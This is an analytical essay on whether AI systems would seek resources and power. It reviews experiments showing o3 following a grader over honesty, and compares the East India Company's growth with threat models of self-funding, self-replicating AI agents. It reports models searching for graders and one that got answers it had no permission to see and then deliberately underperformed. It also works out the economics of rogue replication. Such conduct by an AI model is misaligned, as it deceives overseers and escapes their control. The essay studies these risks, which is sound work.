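Thorstad most doubts the claim that an AI would have no values strong enough to stop it from accumulating resources. Counting reward functions, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't show which one a system will end up with. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

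Thorstad makes the same point about shutdown with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that a system can move around in but never leave, and where it can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible system would treat all those states as equivalent. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to whether a system would avoid shutdown.

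Dreamland weakens the argument about shutdown more than the argument about resources, because extra money helps a system pursue many different goals, whereas extra sheep matter only to goals about sheep. Thorstad's point about values applies to both arguments.

Defenders reply that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the right values. Tarsney describes two ideas behind the worry, without claiming that real systems will have random goals. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The other is that developers may find it hard to confirm before release that a system has the goals they intended. Some agents might be averse to power in itself, but Tarsney notes that someone who knows nothing about an agent's values has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction.

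The usual examples of AI goals going wrong come from simple systems. An agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible learned to put a bucket over its head, and another, rewarded for opening chests, learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand human instructions and morality fairly well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

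This is weak evidence, however, because a model may give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently on a task where doing so earns a higher score. Experiments since 2025 have tested for this difference.

### Experiments on reward-seeking

These experiments use models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward-seeker is a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where its users or developers want something else. Such a model is hard to spot because it behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things.

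Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round this by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader likes one thing and the developers like the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then follows the preferences of the grader it has read about, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

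They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developers, and in each case it picked out the right one. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. In one test the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it did so:

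| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the levels, because all the documents mention honesty a good deal and reading them seems to have made the early version more honest whichever side the grader was on. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's preferences again tended to grow during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. Training in outright cheating also had a large effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage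 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model does not refute the o3 finding, and the two models may have had very different amounts and kinds of training. But it does suggest that RL does not always produce reward-seekers.

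### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Several researchers have tried to explain why a trait spreads during training when nobody is rewarding it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that the mathematics leads to the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as:

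change = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait, w is reproductive success, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In training, an answer's success is how much more likely the update makes it. A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to score better, whether or not it is one of the grading criteria.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that training makes answers more common in proportion to their score, and that a fifth of a model's answers begin by working out what the grader wants. If those answers score 0.8 on average and the rest score 0.5, their share rises from 20 percent to about 29 percent after one round and about 39 percent after a second. Soubki and colleagues report that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in real language models during RL.

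Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a similar framework, which they tested on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that spreading the same total amount of computing across more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training in one environment. A trick that works only there gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, as much as the general habit of asking what the grader wants. If the rounds are split evenly across ten environments, each local trick gets only 100, but the general habit still gets 1,000.

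An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same hypothesis from a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

This suggests a second way an AI system could come to gather resources. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's accounts of instrumental convergence, an agent reasons from a final goal to a useful means. Selection during training could produce the same behavior without that reasoning. If extra computing time, money or access raised a model's scores in many different environments, training could reinforce the habit of getting them, and the model might keep the habit in settings where it had no purpose. None of the experiments described here has shown this, and whether it happens would depend on what the training environments allow a model to acquire.

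### Reward-seeking and resource-seeking

Reward-seeking is therefore not evidence of resource-seeking. A reward-seeker aims for a favourable judgement from the grader, so it would gather resources only where they raise its score. The coding styles and broken promises that Højmark and colleagues measured are not resources. A resource-seeker would gather money, access or computing power beyond what its task needs, to use for something later.

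Reward-seeking and instrumental convergence can overlap. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek reward as an end in itself from models that seek it to protect some other objective, for instance to avoid modification or to gain influence later. The second kind is an example of instrumental convergence in which the resource is approval. The researchers cannot tell the two kinds apart with their method, because both follow the grader while it is monitoring them.

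Some reward-seeking behaviour also involves getting access that a task does not require. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 opened or searched for the grading program in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite a developer's report of a model that obtained answers it had no permission to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In both cases the access helped with the score on the current task, and neither case shows a model building up access for later use.

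A direct test would have to offer an agent resources that it could take but did not need, and change one condition at a time. The table shows what one would expect from three kinds of agent:

| Condition | Agent that only wants to finish its task | Reward-seeker | Resource-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra resources help with the task | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them |
| They do not help, and it believes the grader rewards thrift | Leaves them | Leaves them | Takes them if the cost is low |
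| They do not help, and it believes the grader rewards hoarding | Leaves them | Takes them | Takes them |
| They do not help, and it believes there is no grader | Leaves them | Unclear | Takes them |

The most informative condition is when the agent believes that the grader rewards thrift, because only a resource-seeker would then take what it did not need. Even that result would be ambiguous if the agent suspected a test or valued the grader's approval more than the resources. Researchers would also need to increase the drawbacks of taking resources in steps, from losing a few unused hours of computing time to breaking a rule. An agent that stops at the first serious drawback is much less worrying than one that continues.

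## What the Company's loop shows about AI and what it does not

Experiments on today's models cannot show how a growing AI system would behave over years, so some writers have looked to the history of conquest. They use the East India Company as a precedent both for AI companies, which people run, and for AI systems that might act for themselves. A company and a self-directed AI system would grow for different reasons, and different things could stop them.

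### Who makes the comparison

Most published comparisons liken the Company to modern companies. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, its faculty associate Allison Stanger argues that technology firms, especially AI firms, are repeating past colonisation at a faster pace. Stanger compares the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life. Common Dreams reports a similar warning from William Dalrymple, who thinks governments still have the tools to take such firms apart but lack "the political nerve to use them". A column in ThePrint suggests that a company that monopolised AI might be the most powerful in history, and recalls that the Company was a private corporation that governed an empire.

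Some of these comparisons are only about size. An article in DT Next notes that investors value the chip maker Nvidia, with some 42,000 employees, at over $5 trillion, roughly the GDP of Germany. But market value reflects all of a firm's expected future profits, while GDP measures one year's output. Nvidia also does not collect taxes or have an army.

The news site Talking Points Memo comes closer to describing the revenue-army loop when it says that once the Company had the diwani, its later conquests "could all be funded out of the Bengal tax base". The accounts do not quite support this, since the Company's debt in India tripled between 1793 and 1805.

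The best-known comparison of AI systems to conquerors uses examples other than the Company. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later, how Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168, and how the Portuguese commander Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand. None of them had an overwhelming lead in technology. The essay concludes that a small AI could take over the world without godlike powers, given mildly favourable circumstances.

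The Company is not in that essay, but in a later discussion Kokotajlo called its conquest of India a closer parallel to the Spanish conquests than those of Alexander or Genghis Khan, because British rule lasted long enough to have a large influence on the people under it. The parallel is poor in another respect, because Cortés won quickly with the men he had and the allies he found, while the Company took about ninety years, and what it won in one decade helped to pay for the wars of the next.

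Writing on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has also used the Company as an example of power asymmetry, in which a firm with narrow commercial aims gains leverage and drifts into governing, as an AI system that manages trade or finance might. The same writing usually illustrates instrumental convergence with revolutionary parties, religious orders and expanding government departments. The Company would be a better illustration, because readers can check in its accounts what each gain yielded and what it cost.

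### Different people wanted the same money

Directors wanted dividends, governors wanted security and officers wanted fortunes, and all of them needed money from India. This resembles instrumental convergence, although the three groups did not want quite the same thing.

The directors wanted to ship the surplus revenue to London, while the governors wanted to spend it on regiments. The clerks wanted to make their own fortunes. Talking Points Memo describes how most men went out as "writers", or bookkeepers, and got rich by trading on their own account with the connections that Company work gave them. They needed the Company to be powerful but did not need it to be solvent, since a clerk could get rich in a year when it ran a deficit. The three groups' aims therefore converged on money and influence, and much less on enlarging the land revenue.

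These men were also too much alike to test a claim about agents with very different goals. They came from one country and lived in an economy where money bought almost everything.

The Company's rivals make a more varied sample. Roy writes that the rulers, nobles, commanders and peasant clans of eighteenth-century India were all "desperately seeking money and the means to acquire more money" for war. A Maratha chief, a shareholder in London and a general who had made himself ruler of Mysore differed in rank, religion and ambition, but they competed for the same taxes.

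But the Indian rulers were also in a similar situation, since nearly all of them had armed neighbours. Hyderabad's history suggests that this mattered a great deal. According to Roy, the retreat of the military threat allowed its ruler to settle into a largely peaceful partnership with his landholders from the late eighteenth century. If money had been worth pursuing for any purpose and whatever the drawbacks, we would expect him to have kept trying to take more from them.

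An experiment with AI agents has a similar limitation. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) placed agents in environments where resources were scarce and they needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, the agents produced things of value, exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access. This is some evidence that agents will seek resources without being told to. But an agent that gathered no energy would have stopped, so the environment supplied the motive. Whether the same agents would gather more than they needed is a harder question, and it matters more for instrumental convergence.

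### Gains that led to more gains

The Company is a precedent for runaway growth only if its gains were also cumulative in Van Evera's sense, meaning that each gain made the next one easier. They probably were between 1792 and 1810, but the later conquests in Burma and the Punjab lost money.

The Company's revenue grew surprisingly slowly. Roy puts the revenue of British India at £3 million in 1764, £8 million in 1800, £13 million in 1818 and £21 million in 1853. That is about 2.2 percent a year overall, with a rate of about 2.7 percent until 1818 and half that afterwards. Nogues-Marco's gross figures for 1787–88 to 1857–58 give 2.1 percent. Revenue took eighty-nine years to grow sevenfold, which money lent in London at 5 percent compound interest would have done in forty.

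The Company also did not earn much more from each piece of land. Its revenue grew sevenfold while its territory grew six- or sevenfold over roughly the same period. Some of the new land was poor, which hides improvement elsewhere, but one would normally expect an organisation whose strength helped it gain more strength to have raised its revenue per acre by more.

The Company's army did not grow with its revenue either. The standing army had 153,000 men in 1808 and, by Roy's count, 130,000 in 1832, although revenue had risen by about a third. Bentinck's cuts show that officials could choose to weaken the link between revenue and army size.

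The argument about AI requires a stronger kind of growth than the Company's. An agent may want more computing power whatever its goals, yet gain only a little if each addition does little to help it get the next. The Company's gains were strongly cumulative for perhaps two decades, and they depended on fertile land, existing tax collectors and neighbours who already owed it money.

### Growth without a master plan

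The Company enlarged its army more from immediate fear of the Indian powers than from any long-term design. This part of its history seems the most relevant to AI, but it supports a different argument from instrumental convergence.

Instrumental convergence is about an agent that reasons from a goal to the resources it needs, and it is hard to find such an agent in the Company's case. The directors opposed much of the expansion, and governors were replaced over time. But the Company still had to pay its troops and the interest on its debts, and each new frontier brought a new neighbour that might be a threat. People can build an empire without wanting one if each step looks necessary to whoever decides on it.

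Individuals certainly planned. Wellesley, for example, deliberately sent troops into Awadh and then asked its nawab for land to pay for them. So each step fits the argument about agents fairly well, while the ninety years as a whole fit an argument about structures, meaning the obligations and pressures that remain when the people change.

The two arguments call for different precautions. Developers should test and change an AI system's goals if those goals are the danger, but better goals may not be enough if the danger lies in the structure. Barlow stopped the wars in 1805 and gave land back, but Hastings was fighting again within about a decade. Limits on who could borrow, hire troops or sign treaties would have lasted longer than a cautious governor.

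Growth can also happen without any agent planning. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a population of 100 small models that competed for a fixed computing budget. Each model's "genes" controlled, among other things, how wide it was and how fast it learned, and copying errors acted as mutations. The researchers measured only how many offspring each model produced and whether those offspring were viable. Two mutations swept through the population because they made their carriers produce exact copies of themselves far more often.

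Then a different mutant appeared that had destroyed its own genes and barely trained its model, so its copies presumably took very little compute. In the seventeenth generation it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the eighteenth.

An agent that wanted to survive would have avoided that mutation, but selection favoured it because selection depends only on success in the next generation. The Company was somewhere between an agent with foresight and a process with none. It overreached in Burma and Afghanistan, but its officials could read the accounts, disband troops and hand back provinces. If AI systems come to gather resources through selection during training instead of by reasoning, they may have less foresight than the Company did. That could make them easier to stop, because they would not anticipate attempts to stop them,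 or more destructive while they lasted.

### The rivals who lost

The most obvious objection to using the Company as a precedent is that it was picked because it won. Kokotajlo answers the same objection about the conquistadors by arguing that three such successes from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that there were few failed attempts.

Roy names four major powers that emerged in India from the break-up of the Mughal empire: the Marathas, Mysore, and the English and French East India Companies. Only the English Company built an empire that lasted. The French company is the closest to a control case, since it was also a European trading firm with a base on the south-eastern coast. Better military knowledge does not explain why the English Company succeeded and the Indian states did not, because Indian rulers hired so many European mercenaries that, in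 Roy's view, the two sides' methods had converged.

The Punjab under Ranjit Singh is a less familiar example of the same kind of loop. After coming to power in 1799, he united most of the clans, improved the central finances and used the money to modernise the army. The loop ran for forty years. Rivalry among the clans returned soon after he died in 1839, and the Company annexed the state ten years later.

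This bias affects some parts of the argument more than others. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents would seek, and the losers sought revenue as hard as the Company did, so their cases support it. But their defeat counts heavily against the further step from seeking power to getting it. Anyone who knew only the Company's history would greatly overestimate the chance that a contender with its motives ends up in control.

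One reply is that whether any contender won mattered more to the people of India than which one did. Likewise, a small chance for each AI system could still add up to a large chance that one of many succeeds. But competition does not always produce a single winner. Roy notes that in Europe over the same period, rivalry between states produced several that grew in size and capacity, whereas in India nearly all the contenders ran into fiscal crisis.

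The Company also depended on people who could refuse it. Its lenders could decline to lend, and its home state could withhold help. Teachout (2026) points out in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* that even after Parliament had let the Company command armies and collect taxes, it was deep in debt and held 17 million pounds (by weight) of unsold tea. Parliament rescued it but attached conditions. In 1857 many of its sepoys mutinied, and within a year or so the Crown had replaced it.

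An AI company has investors, staff and a home government, so this part of the comparison carries over well. It carries over less well if AI systems do the work of the staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how, in that situation, a head of state or a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan a seizure of power, or to hack and take over the military's own autonomous systems. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In an AI-enabled coup the aims are still human, but the plotters need the consent of fewer people, and it hardly matters whether the AI has goals of its own.

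### An agent that pays for its own copies

Growth run by an AI system would look different. The simplest version is a program that earns money, uses it to rent computing power and starts more copies of itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a threat model of "rogue replication" in 2024, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues have since worked out the steps in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026).

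In their scheme an agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of servers and storage, of payment fees, and of failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can still lose everything if its host closes one account, so it has to copy itself to other hosts. It persists only if new copies start faster than people shut old ones down.

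Qu and colleagues state these as separate conditions, but money connects them, because an agent that only breaks even can never afford a copy. The condition for conquest to pay for itself, R − G > i × C, can cover both if R is a copy's monthly earnings, G is its running costs, C is the cost of starting it, and i is the monthly chance that somebody shuts it down, rather than the interest rate. A copy then has to earn back the cost of a replacement before somebody shuts it down.

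Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy costs $400 to start, earns $600 a month, costs $500 a month to run, and has a 10 percent chance of shutdown each month. On average, it lasts ten months and saves $1,000, enough to start two and a half new copies. The table shows the results of changing one or two of these conditions at a time.

| Case | Monthly surplus | Average life | Saved before shutdown | Copies it can start |
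|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 | 10 months | $1,000 | 2.5 |
| Hosts find it sooner | $100 | 3 months | $300 | 0.75 |
| Its prices fall | $30 | 10 months | $300 | 0.75 |
| It steals computing power | $500 | 1 month | $500 | 1.25 |

The population dies out when the last figure is below one. In the starting case, 100 copies save $10,000 in a month, start 25 more and lose 10, so their number grows by 15 percent a month. The Company's revenue grew by roughly two-thirds between the grant of the diwani in 1765 and the India Act of 1784, if it kept to its average rate for those decades. The copies would grow by as much in under four months. A regulator of such agents would therefore have to act much faster than Parliament, which took nineteen years to create a Board of Control.

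Stolen computing power resembles plunder. Someone else pays the running costs, but the owner will probably notice the theft. The agents' ordinary earnings resemble the Company's trade more than its land tax, because each new copy of an agent has to find customers, whereas the Company could force a conquered district to pay every year. This is the biggest difference between the two loops, and here the Company's history makes runaway growth by AI agents look less likely.

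The agent's developer could also take a share. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus from it into a wallet shared with the developer, as a kind of tax. In the starting case, the developer could take up to 60 percent before growth stopped. The Company's directors had a similar claim on Bengal's surplus.

Agents that work together could change the arithmetic. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that expand by hacking into computers, so their agents are closer to conquerors than to traders. If N agents make one joint attempt in each period τ, then:

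τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

Here p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the period. The population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ. Because a bigger group can search more possibilities, p rises with N, and the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

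In another invented example, each success adds half an agent for every existing one, and a tenth of the agents are lost in each period, so the population shrinks unless at least 20 percent of attempts succeed. Ten agents succeed 10 percent of the time, and every tenfold increase in their number cuts the chance of failure by about a fifth. The population then needs at least 33 agents to grow, even slowly, and with 32 it slowly dies out. Crawley and Tanaka's main practical point is that the population would shrink in a safety test on ten agents, which might falsely reassure the testers. They present the model as a toy and don't use it to make numerical predictions.

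### What would take the place of debt and of poor land

The Company could not easily get rid of its debts or its soldiers. Dismissing a regiment meant settling its arrears, paying pensions and risking a mutiny. An AI agent can stop renting a server at the end of the month, and it would find it hard to borrow because it has no legal identity. So the need to meet old obligations gives a self-funding agent much less reason to expand than it gave the Company.

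An AI company that has borrowed to build data centres owes interest whether or not customers come, and it may respond by looking for new markets for its computing capacity. Debt-driven annexation, so far as it happened at all, is therefore a better guide to how AI companies behave than to how AI agents do.

Diminishing returns would affect both. Crawley and Tanaka assume that κ and μ stay constant, but point out that both could change as the population grows. Computers with weak security would become scarce, which would lower κ, and a larger group might be easier to detect, which would raise μ. Either change would give growth an upper limit as well as a threshold, much like Turchin's equation for states. Qu and colleagues add that profit opportunities decay as platforms change their rules and defenders respond.

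For an agent that sells its work, the equivalent of poor land would be a crowded market. Suppose that in the starting case every ten extra copies lower each copy's monthly earnings by $1. At 700 copies, each earns $540, and its $40 surplus just covers replacing the copies that people shut down, so growth stops with nothing left over. At 350 copies, each has $35 a month left after replacements, or $12,250 for the whole group, which is the highest monthly total the group can reach.

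An agent that controlled all the copies and wanted money for some further purpose would stop at 350 copies. If each copy instead kept its own earnings and went on copying itself whenever that was profitable, the population would reach 700. The population grows largest with the least planning, and a goal that requires resources can limit growth as well as drive it.

### What the tests have found

In tests, AI models can now do many of the tasks involved in the copying half of this loop. *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, split replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines afterwards. It tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of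 succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, and on nine of them in the hardest versions of the tasks.

The models could navigate computing providers' websites and send cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed an identity check of the kind banks use, which required them to fake a photograph and a matching ID. The AI Security Institute expected better image generators to change that soon. It also cautioned that passing every task would not show that a model can replicate by itself, although a model that fails them probably cannot.

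Models have improved since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) shows in tests that several models can copy themselves onto a vulnerable server, and that the copies can do the same.

There is much less evidence for the earning half of the loop. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that starts on one server set up by a person, then rents more servers and pays for them in Bitcoin. The researchers ran the real code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, which is a fair test of whether the software can buy and install new machines. Only a real market can show whether enough customers would pay for the service, and a fleet that cannot cover its rent disappears when the leases run out.

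Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which the best agents completed 2.5 percent to a professional standard, though agents have become much more capable since. They also cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with both that income and that running cost would clear $32 a week before paying for tools and failed attempts, and would need about three months to save the $400 for a single copy.
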